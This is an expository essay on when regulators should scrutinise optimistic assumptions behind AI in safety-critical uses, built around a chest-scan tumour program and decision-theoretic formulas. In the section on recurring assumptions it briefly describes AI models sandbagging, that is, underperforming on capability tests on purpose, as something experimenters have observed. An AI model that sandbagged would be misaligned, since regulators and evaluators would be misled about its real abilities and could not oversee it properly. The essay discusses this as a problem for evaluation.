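# The cost asymmetry argument for questioning optimistic assumptions about AI in safety-critical regulation

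## The argument and the terms it uses

The cost asymmetry argument is that a regulator should question the optimistic assumptions behind a request to use artificial intelligence where failure can kill people or do great damage. The reason given is that questioning an assumption takes little effort, while acting on a false one can do great harm.

Suppose a company asks a medical regulator for permission to sell a program that looks for tumours in chest scans. The company admits that the program misses some tumours, but says a radiologist will also read every scan and catch the program's mistakes. The regulator can accept this claim or ask for proof.

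Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program misses 10 tumours in every 100, and the company's risk estimate assumes that the radiologist catches nine of those 10. Together they then miss one tumour in 100. If radiologists who have come to trust the program catch only five of the 10, the combined misses rise to five in 100. The regulator has then approved a product that, in use, leaves five times as many tumours undetected as the application estimated, even though the program performs exactly as the company described.

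American law already relies on an assumption of this kind. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) covers this exemption. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that programs that analyse medical images do not qualify, so the tumour program would still count as a device. For other programs, one condition given in Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* is that the maker intends clinicians to be able to review the basis of a recommendation themselves, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. That intention is weak evidence that clinicians will actually review it.

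The FDA holds that software for time-critical decisions may not leave enough time for independent review, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency also points to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, as Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* notes. Overall, though, the January 2026 guidance lets more products reach the market without prior review, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026).

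### The argument in steps

1. An assumption behind the request may be false.
2. If it is false and the regulator acts on it, the result will be very costly.
3. Questioning the assumption is cheap.
4. If the assumption is false, questioning has a fair chance of exposing the error.
5. Therefore the regulator should question the assumption before relying on it.

The argument has no single originator. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make a similar case, proposing that AI developers publish the assumptions behind their safety tests and justify each one, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio emphasizes the second step in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. Because the stakes are so high, he wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. Neither text includes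 all the steps, and the list above is a reconstruction.

The fourth premise, which is the easiest to forget, concerns the detection rate of scrutiny, meaning the probability that it exposes a false assumption. Suppose the regulator of the tumour program asks hospitals for a letter confirming that their radiologists are careful. The letter would cost little, but its detection rate would be near zero, since a hospital with careless radiologists would send the same letter. The regulator could instead ask for a trial in which radiologists read scans alongside the program, including scans with known tumours that the program missed, and count how many of those tumours the radiologists catch. The trial would have a good deal higher detection rate, but it would also cost more. A form of questioning that satisfies the third or fourth premise may therefore fail the other, so someone who defends the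 argument has to name one that satisfies both.

There is also an unstated condition. Even a flawless trial gains nothing if the regulator would approve the product whatever the result. (How much doubt, damage, expense and detection it takes to justify the asking is a matter of arithmetic, and a short formula covers it.)

The company pays for the trial, while patients are harmed if tumours are missed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes this as a market failure, because companies have less reason to spend money preventing harm that falls on third parties or is hard to trace. This is an argument for having a regulator question optimistic assumptions, but it leaves open how much questioning the regulator should do.

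### Regulators, approval decisions and safety cases

A regulator is a public body that a legislature has charged with keeping a class of products or activities safe. In the United States, the FDA does this for medical devices and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does it for motor vehicles. Regulators get involved at different stages. The National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) contrasts aviation, where the authority generally takes part early in development, with cars, where it more often arrives near the end. The timing probably affects how much work it takes to question an assumption, because an engineer can design around a doubtful one more easily on a drawing than in a finished vehicle.

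A regulator can allow a use of AI, refuse it, or allow it on conditions, for instance only in hospitals that keep a second reader on duty. It can err by allowing a system that is not safe enough (a false approval) or by blocking or delaying one that is (a false refusal). In its simplest form, the cost asymmetry argument assumes that only false approvals do serious harm, and much of the dispute about it comes from people who think false refusals do too.

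An applicant can set out its grounds in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the tumour program, the top claim might be that the product leaves no more than one tumour in 100 unnoticed. That claim would rest on a claim about the program, supported by test results, and a claim about the radiologist, perhaps with no evidence attached. Writing the argument out shows where evidence is missing. AI systems tend to have more such gaps in evidence than older technology. Bengio and colleagues write that a system in a mature safety-critical industry often has to meet a numerical reliability threshold, whereas computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

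The tumour program's reliance on a radiologist is also unusual by the standards of other fields. The National Academies committee found that medical AI commonly advises a practitioner who remains responsible for the patient. It judged this generally inconsistent with many approaches to safety-critical systems, in which the maker must ensure compliance without human intervention and demonstrate it before deployment. In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reported in October that health care provider groups were lobbying the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of such devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

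### Scrutiny and restriction

"Questioning" an assumption can mean either scrutiny or restriction. Scrutiny is asking for the assumption's grounds and testing them, without yet refusing or limiting the use of AI. Restriction is refusing, delaying or limiting that use. The premise that questioning costs little is plausible for scrutiny but doubtful for restriction.

Barnett and Thiergart propose both scrutiny and restriction. The scrutiny is a list of assumptions, with justifications and outside review. The restriction is that regulation could forbid a developer to continue if the list is missing or the reviewers find the justifications inadequate. The list requires staff time and experts' fees, while a halt withholds the system's benefits for as long as it lasts. The small expense of questioning assumptions therefore supports requiring the list but not the halt, which needs a separate argument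 about how likely and how bad the harm is. Barnett and Thiergart have such an argument because they are writing about catastrophic risks, but a regulator cannot simply apply it to tumour programs.

In practice, questioning a system and restricting it can overlap. A product that needs approval before sale stays off the market while the regulator waits for answers, so even a modest question can delay it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, told the FDA in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a framework poorly calibrated "in either direction" risks delaying patients' access to beneficial tools. Sometimes a government restricts a system in order to examine it. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, report that OpenAI first offered its GPT-5.6 model only to "trusted partners", at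 the US government's request, to allow time for capability assessments. OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9.

The delay a question causes depends on the test used to answer it. In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is neither draft nor final guidance. Its methods, as summarised in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), range from re-analysis of existing data from real patients, through "shadow deployment", in which the device runs in a live workflow without affecting anyone's care, to full prospective clinical studies. The FDA also asks whether it could tolerate more uncertainty at approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. That would shorten the wait, but patients who use the device before the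 question is answered would bear the risk.

### Assumptions that recur in AI approvals

An optimistic assumption is one that, if false, makes the real risk higher than the estimate on which the decision rests. Five are common.

- Test results carry over to use. Bengio and colleagues give the name "evaluation gap" to the finding that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict what happens afterwards. In one study they cite, language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, unsafe medical advice among them, while scoring about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models.

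- Human supervision works. This is the assumption about the radiologist, and its record is mixed enough to need a separate look. It also depends on who the human is. The FDA is considering whether software for patients carries more risk than software for professionals, Arnold & Porter report, because patients may be less able to judge an output.

- Failures are independent. If two checks each miss one error in ten and their misses are unrelated, one error in 100 gets past both. If they stumble over the same cases, the figure is one in ten and the second check has added nothing. A hospital that has one AI product verify another may be in this position without knowing it, since a small number of models underpin a great many applications. Bengio and colleagues add that even separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways.

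- Errors can be reversed. A regulator may accept a doubtful system on the understanding that the maker can fix or withdraw it later. For models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) anyone can download, withdrawal is impossible. Where withdrawal is possible, repairs after deployment still disrupt the operations that have come to depend on the system. And a repair does not help the patient whom the first version harmed.

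- A weak test score means a weak system. Barnett and Thiergart find this assumption in developers' safety plans. Testers set a model "proxy tasks" that stand in for something dangerous, and if they cannot get it to do well, they infer that it lacks the ability. The inference fails if the testers did not draw out all that the model can do, if the model has a route to the harm that bypasses the proxy task, or if it underperforms strategically. Bengio and colleagues note that experimenters have observed such underperformance, known as sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart think the assumption may be defensible for misuse by outsiders, because testers can have fuller access to the model than any member of the public. For harm that a system might do on its own, they see no clear way to justify it at present.

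In this argument, an "optimistic" assumption is one that, if true, makes the system safer. It is optimistic to assume that a system has an ability that protects people, such as detecting tumours, or that it lacks a dangerous one. Someone who thinks AI is overrated can therefore make an optimistic assumption by claiming that a model cannot do something dangerous. Lives may depend on that claim, and if it is wrong, the damage is the same whether a sceptic or a salesman made it.

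Claims of that sort have become outdated as models have improved. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends before December 2025, report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. At that point AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By December 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Hiscott and colleagues report that the US government had Anthropic restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over concern about their cyberattack abilities. A regulator relying on a finding that no available model can do some dangerous thing should check when the finding was made.

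### The evidence dilemma

For regulators, the argument arises in what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". The best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess, and major legislation typically takes years. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious damage in the meantime.

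Scrutiny looks like a middle course between the two because it produces evidence without committing the regulator to a ban, which is a large part of the argument's appeal. But the dilemma also weakens the fourth premise, since the conditions that make evidence scarce also make errors hard to expose. Developers hold information about training data and internal test results that outsiders never see. Bengio and colleagues also warn that a risk isn't necessarily low because testers found no sign of it, as testers with limited access or resources often miss faults. Commercial pressure adds to the difficulty. In *The AI Safety Paradox*, Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026) reviewed 333 sources on AI in engineered systems and found that pressure to deploy untested technology quickly can displace both governance and assurance, though they also note that engineered systems get significantly more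 scrutiny than consumer products.

People who accept most of these premises still disagree about what to do. Some would apply more scrutiny when the stakes are higher, and others would refuse approval until the developer has shown that the system is safe. Some critics reply that delay and refusal also lead to deaths, and others that regulators should question pessimistic assumptions just as hard.

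## Calculating when scrutiny is worth its cost

Six quantities settle whether a regulator gains by questioning an assumption before it decides on a system:

- p, the probability that the assumption is false;
- L, the loss from a false approval;
- B, the benefit of a sound approval;
- c, the cost of scrutiny, including any delay it causes;
- d, the detection rate;
- f, the chance of a false refusal, meaning the probability that scrutiny condemns an assumption that is in fact true.

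L, B and c have to be in the same unit. Refusal counts as zero because an unused system neither harms nor helps anyone. The calculation still includes the people a good system would have helped, since a regulator that refuses it forgoes B. To keep the algebra short, we assume that the system is safe enough exactly when the optimistic assumption is true, and that the regulator refuses the system if scrutiny finds a fault and approves it otherwise.

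### The formula

Take a regulator that would otherwise approve. Without scrutiny it gains B if the assumption is true and loses L if the assumption is false, so approval is worth on average:

(1 − p)·B − p·L

With scrutiny, the regulator still gains B if the assumption is true and the test clears it. It still loses L if the assumption is false and the test misses the fault. Every other case ends in refusal and counts as zero. Scrutiny followed by a decision is therefore worth:

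(1 − p)(1 − f)·B − p(1 − d)·L − c

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the gain from scrutiny:

p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·B − c

The first term is the loss that scrutiny prevents. The second is the benefit lost when scrutiny leads to the rejection of good systems, and the third is the cost of the scrutiny itself.

Suppose the regulator of the tumour program thinks there is a 2% chance that radiologists will not catch the program's mistakes as promised. Using invented numbers again, let L = 100, B = 5 and c = 0.5, and let the trial have a detection rate of 0.6 and a false refusal rate of 0.1. The trial prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.6 × 100 = 1.2. False refusals lose an expected benefit of 0.98 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.49, and the trial costs 0.5, which leaves an expected gain of 0.21.

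If the detection rate falls to 0.4, the prevented loss drops to 0.8, the other two terms stay the same, and the gain becomes −0.19. The regulator would then do better to approve the program without the trial, even though the loss from a false approval is 20 times the benefit of a sound one and 200 times the cost of the trial. The break-even detection rate is just under 0.5. So knowing the cost asymmetry alone, that L is large and c is small, isn't enough to tell whether the question is worth asking.

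### When to approve, scrutinise or refuse

The formula above applies only if the regulator would approve by default. Approval without scrutiny has a positive expected value when (1 − p)·B is greater than p·L, which rearranges to:

p < B/(B + L)

In the example the threshold is 5/105, or about 4.8%. If the assumption is more doubtful than that, a regulator with no further evidence should refuse. Scrutiny then has a different job, which is to rescue good systems from refusal. Since refusal is worth zero, the gain is simply the full value of scrutinising and then deciding:

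(1 − p)(1 − f)·B − p(1 − d)·L − c

Setting each gain to zero and solving for p shows that the trial is worth running when p is between about 1.7% and about 9.0%. The table gives the expected value of each choice at five levels of doubt.

| p | Approve at once | Scrutinise first | Refuse at once | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.95 | 3.56 | 0 | Approve |
| 2% | 2.90 | 3.11 | 0 | Scrutinise |
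| 4% | 0.80 | 2.22 | 0 | Scrutinise |
| 6% | −1.30 | 1.33 | 0 | Scrutinise |
| 10% | −5.50 | −0.45 | 0 | Refuse |

The trial is worth running only when p is neither too low nor too high, because a test with errors can change the regulator's estimate only by a limited amount. At p = 0.5%, a bad result raises the probability that the assumption is false to 2.9%, which is still under the threshold, so the regulator should approve anyway. At p = 12%, a clean result lowers the probability only to 5.7%, and the regulator should still refuse. The result can change the decision if p is between about 0.8% and 10.1%. The band in which the trial is worth running is narrower, because near the edges of that range the improvement in the decision is smaller than the trial's cost of 0.5.

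Factories face a similar choice when they decide whether a supplier's production process meets a specification. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) derives the same kind of threshold from the costs of accepting a bad process and rejecting a good one. If the first error costs twenty times as much as the second, the factory should accept a process only if it has at most a 1 in 21 chance of being bad, again 4.8%. In the paper's simulations and industrial case, allowing for the unequal costs mainly changed decisions about processes close to the threshold.

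In this example, the width of the band depends much more on the trial's detection rate than on its cost. Halving the cost to 0.25 widens the band only slightly, to between 1.2% and 9.6%. Raising the detection rate to 0.9 at the original cost widens it to between 1.1% and 27.6%.

With p at 2% and the original test, scrutiny is worthwhile only if L is between about 83 and 489. Below 83, the damage is too small to justify the trial. Above 489, the faults that the test misses are so dangerous that even a clean result wouldn't justify the trial, and the regulator should refuse at once. Greater danger therefore strengthens the case for scrutiny up to a point, after which it favors restriction unless someone can devise a better test.

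### The value of information

The gain from scrutiny is an example of what decision theorists call the value of information, which is how much a decision's expected result improves when the decision-maker sees a piece of evidence first. The engineer Ronald Howard worked out the idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966), reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). Howard imagines a clairvoyant who can remove an uncertainty completely, and asks how much the decision-maker should pay him. No real experiment on the same question can be worth more than that amount.

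For the tumour program at p = 2%, the clairvoyant would be worth p·L = 2, because he would prevent the entire expected loss from a false approval and never condemn a good system. The actual trial is worth 0.71 before subtracting its cost. A regulator that did not know d or f could still reject any trial costing more than 2.

By the same reasoning, even perfect information is never worth more than B, however large L grows, because the regulator can always avoid the loss by refusing approval. Information adds value by letting the regulator approve good systems without also approving bad ones. The severity of a possible disaster therefore doesn't justify a trial at almost any expense, since refusal would prevent the disaster too.

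Howard also shows that the most uncertain question need not be the most valuable one to answer. In his example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs, which could be anything from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which could be anything from 0 to 2. Without learning either, the company can earn an average profit of 27/96 with its best bid. Learning its own costs would add 1/96 to that, while learning the rival bid would add 27/96. The rival bid's range is only twice as wide, but the company can use that information by bidding just below it. By the same reasoning, a regulator would first question the assumptions whose failure would change its decision, even if it has larger doubts about something else.

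### Good's theorem

Defenders of scrutiny can appeal to a stronger result. In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes three forerunners of Good's proof: an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a closely related argument that Hosiasson published in 1931, and a proof by Leonard Savage in 1954.

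The proof is that a regulator that waits for the test can choose the best act for each result, while one that decides now must choose a single act to cover them all. The regulator that waits may still choose the same act every time, so on average it cannot do worse. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to taxation, where a government that can pick the best tax regime for each state will raise at least as much total income as one that must impose a single regime on the whole country.

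As Skyrms states in *The Value of Knowledge*, the improvement is strictly positive only if some possible result would change the decision. This is the mathematical form of a condition that the cost asymmetry argument relies on but doesn't state.

The first of Good's conditions is that the evidence is free. Ahmed and Salow explain that this rules out costs in time and lost opportunity as well as money. Under the cost asymmetry argument, questioning costs little but is not free, so Good's theorem can't replace the calculation. The theorem guarantees only that the value of a test before its cost is not negative. At p = 1%, for example, the trial of the tumour program is worth about 0.1 before its cost, so running it at a cost of 0.5 would leave the regulator about 0.4 worse off.

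Even that guarantee assumes that the decision-maker uses the evidence rationally. In Skyrms's version, the decision-maker has to revise its beliefs correctly after seeing the result, then choose the best act, and be certain in advance that it will do both. Suppose a regulator relies on a certificate that is withheld from one applicant in ten at random, so that d and f are both 0.1. If it refuses every applicant without a certificate, the formula gives −0.29 before any cost, because the regulator rejects a tenth of the good systems and catches only a tenth of the bad ones. A rational regulator would ignore the certificate and lose nothing, but one whose rules force it to act on the certificate can't avoid the loss.

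The test must also not change what it tests. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is. A trial of radiologists could have a milder version of this problem if they read scans more carefully when they know someone is counting their misses.

Philosophers have found stranger exceptions. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who would rather not learn the villain's name first because that would spoil the novel. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock with 60 positions for its hand, which an observer can read only to within one position either way. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so the observer now expects an even number, which is wrong. The same kind of error occurs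 wherever the hand is, so someone about to bet on whether the number is odd or even would do better not to look.

These cases show that the theorem is less obvious than it sounds, but they matter less to a regulator than the fact that tests cost something. The uncertainty of most regulatory evidence is not a serious obstacle either, because *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends the theorem to one way of updating on uncertain evidence, and Skyrms covers others.

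### When the safety argument is itself wrong

So far p has been the regulator's own estimate. For severe accidents an applicant may offer a very small number instead, backed by an elaborate argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a number is the probability of disaster on the condition that the argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A is the soundness of the argument, the probability that the regulator needs is:

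P(X) = P(X given A)·P(A) + P(X given not A)·P(not A)

Suppose the applicant claims a risk of one in a million. The regulator thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and that the risk would be 1% if it did. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes just under one in a million to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. The total is therefore about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the claimed figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so the applicant would gain almost nothing by refining the calculation until it gave one in a billion.

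Correcting the risk estimate can reverse a decision. If a disaster counts as a loss of a million units and the system's benefit is 5 units, a one-in-a-million risk means an average loss of one unit, and approval looks worthwhile. At one in ten thousand, the average loss is 100 units, and approval no longer looks worthwhile.

Ord and colleagues' main case comes from particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists had put the chance that it would produce a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. Their argument took around 30 steps. If each step had even a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake was about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the argument was meant to bound. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in its safety argument. *Judicial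 Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. It is hard to believe that any human argument is that reliable.

Ord and colleagues use retractions of scientific papers to estimate how often such arguments fail. One statistical model put the retraction rate at between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The risk of disaster if the argument fails is harder to estimate, and they admit that nobody has much idea of it for the Large Hadron Collider. This is the weakest part of their method. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and once Tegmark and Bostrom had repaired the gap, they put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year. The estimate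 of one in ten thousand above depends on a guess of 1%, and dividing that guess by ten divides the estimate by nearly ten.

Ord and colleagues' point depends on the claimed risk being so low that almost any alternative is higher. For ordinary risks, they accept that doubt about an argument could lower the estimate as well as raise it, since the true risk might be lower than claimed. The correction hardly matters for the tumour program. If the company claims that the program misses one tumour in 100, and there is a 1% chance that its argument is flawed and the true figure is five in 100, the average rises only to 1.04 in 100.

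Another worry is that the method would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that any action is perfectly safe. Writers on existential risk call an extreme form of this problem "Pascal's mugging", in which even tiny probabilities count, so anyone can block a project by describing a large enough catastrophe. The arithmetic above has this weakness, since raising L without limit always ends in refusal. Ord and colleagues reply that when no plausible mechanism links an act, such as dropping a pencil, to a disaster, the disaster seems just as likely if one doesn't act, and the two possibilities cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI risk with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, answers that the probabilities of disaster claimed for AI are far from tiny. That reply helps with the most capable general systems, but it doesn't justify assigning an enormous L to a program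 that reads chest scans without describing how the loss would come about.

One way to guard against an unreliable argument is to add a second that doesn't depend on it. Ord and colleagues praise a later analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider for doing this. Its first argument was that any such black holes would quickly evaporate. The second, in case they didn't, was that cosmic rays, which are particles from space, cause similar collisions without visible harm. Stable black holes from the collider could be dangerous while those from cosmic rays were harmless only if black holes rapidly shed their electric charge, which current physics suggests they could not do. Finally, even stable, neutral black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one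 fails. Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculations, and having one team try to show that the risk is real while another assesses it neutrally.

### Chains of assumptions

A safety case usually depends on several assumptions all being true. Suppose it depends on ten independent assumptions, each 95% likely to be true. The probability that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%. A reviewer who checks them one at a time may find nothing alarming, even though there is about a 40% chance that at least one is false. To reduce that chance to the 4.8% threshold from the tumour example, each assumption would have to be about 99.5% likely to be true.

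The 60% figure applies when the ten assumptions are independent and the safety case depends on every one of them. If they tend to hold or fail together, the chance that all ten hold could be as high as 95%. If they tend to fail separately, it could be as low as 50%. Where the assumptions concern backups, and any one of them is enough to prevent the harm, adding more backups lowers the risk, as long as they don't fail for a common reason.

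A false assumption doesn't always make a system unsafe. The system may have enough safety margin to tolerate a moderate error in some of the ten assumptions. The regulator should therefore treat 40% as the chance that at least one of them is false, and ask separately which errors would be serious.

When safety depends on a chain of assumptions, checking them together can be worth more than the sum of checking each alone. Suppose a system is safe only if two unrelated assumptions are both true, and each has a 10% chance of being false. With L = 100 and B = 5 as before, the regulator should refuse approval. Checking only one assumption is worth nothing, because even if it is true, the other leaves a 10% risk, which is above the threshold, so the regulator should still refuse. But if it checks both perfectly, there is an 81% chance that both are true and that it can safely approve, which is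 worth 0.81 × 5 = 4.05. Similarly, for Howard's bidding company, learning both its own costs and the rival bid would add 29/96, slightly more than 28/96, the sum of what each fact would add alone. A regulator that evaluates each check separately can thus conclude that none is worthwhile, even when doing them all would be.

### When p and L are unknown

In practice the regulator has to estimate p and L. The record of past assumptions about AI gives some guidance on p, and studies of audits and inspections give some on c and d, but both leave wide ranges. The formula can still be useful, because the regulator only needs to know whether p lies below, between or above two boundaries. In the tumour example, someone who thinks p is 2% and someone who thinks it is 8% should agree to hold the trial.

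Disagreement between experts can itself be a reason for scrutiny when their estimates fall on opposite sides of the band. Suppose one expert puts p at 1%, and so should want to approve at once, while another puts it at 15% and should want to refuse at once. A regulator that trusts them equally should use the average, 8%, because both formulas are linear in p. Since 8% is inside the band, the regulator should hold a trial, even though neither expert would have recommended one.

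Averaging is less safe when L is also uncertain. The formulas depend on p multiplied by L, and if the two tend to be high together, the average of the product is greater than the product of the averages. This could happen with the tumour program if radiologists are most likely to overlook its mistakes in overworked hospitals, where patients also have the fewest later chances of a correct diagnosis. Multiplying separate estimates of p and L would then understate the expected loss, even if each estimate were sensible.

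These calculations assume that the regulator is willing to attach weights to the possibilities. Some philosophers think the honest response to thin evidence is an imprecise probability, such as "between 1% and 20%", with no weights inside the range. In the tumour example, that range includes some values of p at which the regulator should approve, some at which it should scrutinise and some at which it should refuse. Good's theorem also helps less here, because Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that it does not carry over to imprecise probabilities under the plausible existing rules for deciding with them. In the published version, they prefer rules that merely permit a decision-maker to avoid free evidence over rules that sometimes require avoiding it. Other rules don't use probabilities. One is maximin, which picks the option with the least bad worst case. People who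 want approval withheld until safety is shown sometimes rely on maximin, or on the value of keeping options open.

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tests small language models on decisions where some information is missing. In one case, a model must choose whether to offer a struggling student academic support. Unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so the model should offer support if the chance of dropping out is above about 9%. When the researchers withhold one of the costs, the model cannot calculate this threshold, so the correct response is to state the probability, name the missing cost and make no decision.

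A regulator can do the first two but not the third. If it makes no decision, a product that needs approval stays off the market, which is a refusal, and a product already in use stays in use. *Big Bang, Low Bar* makes the same point about risk management in general, arguing that when doing nothing is one of the options, there is no alternative to working with rough and contested probabilities. When even those are lacking, the outcome depends on the burden of proof, the rule for who must supply the evidence and who wins if it is missing.

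## The case for scaling scrutiny to the stakes, and how regulators do it

Some people accept a moderate form of the cost asymmetry argument, in which a regulator asks for the grounds of every assumption that would change its decision if false. The regulator should then test those assumptions in proportion to the harm that would result if they were false. Asking a company to write down its assumptions costs roughly the same for an appointment scheduler as for a reactor control. Testing them can cost much more, so the regulator saves the expensive tests for cases where lives depend on the result.

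People who hold this view can agree with critics of regulation that regulators have few staff, that long inquiries keep good products from patients, and that most assumptions in most applications are true. These are reasons to ration scrutiny, as the moderate rule does. For example, the maker of the tumour program may assume that a hospital can install it in a day. If that is false, the hospital loses some time but no patient is harmed, so the regulator does not need to investigate it. The claim that radiologists will catch the program's mistakes deserves a trial, because patients could be harmed if it is false.

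Applying the rule also takes less information than fully calculating when scrutiny is worthwhile. A regulator can often rank assumptions by the damage their failure would do, even when it can't say how likely each one is to fail.

### Looking for reasons a safety argument might fail

Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, bring this way of thinking from aircraft and nuclear engineering in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025). They think AI assurance could go wrong in three ways: it could address the wrong risks, use techniques too weak for the risks it does address, or fail to explain its claims to the public.

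Bloomfield and Rushby's best evidence comes from aviation. Engineers verify flight software by checking that it does what its specification requires, and they report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure at this step. They trace the failures to an earlier step, where engineers check that the safety requirements cover all the hazards. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice after an automatic system called MCAS pushed the nose down in response to a faulty reading. Boeing's engineers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single sensor.

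If this is right, the most dangerous errors are in the assumptions engineers make before they write any code, and under the moderate view regulators would examine those assumptions. That would not justify relaxing checks on the code, since aviation may have a clean record on verification because it spends so much on it.

To find such errors, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend searching for "defeaters", which are claims that express doubt about part of a safety argument. A reviewer can attach one to any claim, piece of evidence or step of reasoning. Before the safety case is complete, its authors must either refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. They keep the refuted ones on file so that a later reviewer with the same doubt can see how they answered it.

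Take the claim that radiologists will catch nine out of ten of the tumours that the program misses. A reviewer might attach these defeaters:

- The radiologists in the trial had used the program for a week, and after a year they may trust it more.
- The trial scans contained far more tumours than a normal day's work, which kept the readers alert.
- Hospitals that buy the program may give radiologists less time for each scan.

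Specific evidence could settle each doubt. The second, for instance, could be tested in a trial where tumours are as rare as they are in practice.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want reviewers to ask how much a piece of evidence adds to their belief in a claim, and whether it would support the opposite claim just as well. Suppose radiologists in a trial catch 18 of 20 tumours that the program missed. That result is more than 1,500 times as likely at a true catch rate of 90% as at 50%. A hospital's letter vouching for its staff would be about as likely at either rate, so it would add almost nothing.

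Even the strong result applies only to the trial. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish what a test measured from the useful claim someone wants to draw from it, and require a theory to connect the two. They think such theories are mostly missing for AI, and that current methods such as red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, provide "very low confidence".

They would make the rigour of a review depend on the decision as well as the system. A regulator should consider how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone noticed, and whether anyone could undo it. Allowing the tumour program in two hospitals that rescan every patient after six months is a much less critical decision than allowing the same program nationwide.

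One worry is that a reviewer can always raise another doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby want arguments so complete that no conceivable new information would change the conclusion, a standard few AI systems could meet today. In practice, much would depend on which doubts the regulator let the applicant accept as remaining risks. Under a proportionate approach, the reviewer can stop when no remaining doubt is serious enough to change the decision.

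A more practical danger is that the search becomes a ritual. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines how AI researchers have adapted safety cases for the most advanced models. It finds that the researchers mostly write them after development has finished, to justify a release, and argue that a model is safe because testers found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft engineers also rely on tests, such as firing birds at engines, but their case for an engine includes the design decisions they made throughout its development. In one AI template, a claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on test evidence, with no argument to connect them. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which the safety case merely rubber-stamps a conclusion. A regulator that demands more documents as the stakes rise could therefore get more paperwork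 without closer scrutiny.

### Declaring and justifying assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart apply similar thinking to the tests that AI developers run for dangerous abilities. They identify ten assumptions behind such tests. Three concern existing models, and one of these is that testers have thought of every way a model could do harm. The other seven concern future models.

Developers plan to watch future models for "precursor" abilities, which should appear before the dangerous ones, and to stop when they see them. This works only if a model can't acquire the dangerous ability without the precursor, and if enough training separates the two for a test to fall in between. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently show that such a gap exists, because both abilities might come from the same improvement and arrive together. They are more hopeful about tracking the inputs that make models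 more capable, including computing power, data and algorithms, provided that developers report them honestly. A good track record could give people reason to trust forecasts of ability, but none exists yet, and there may be few generations of models left to build one.

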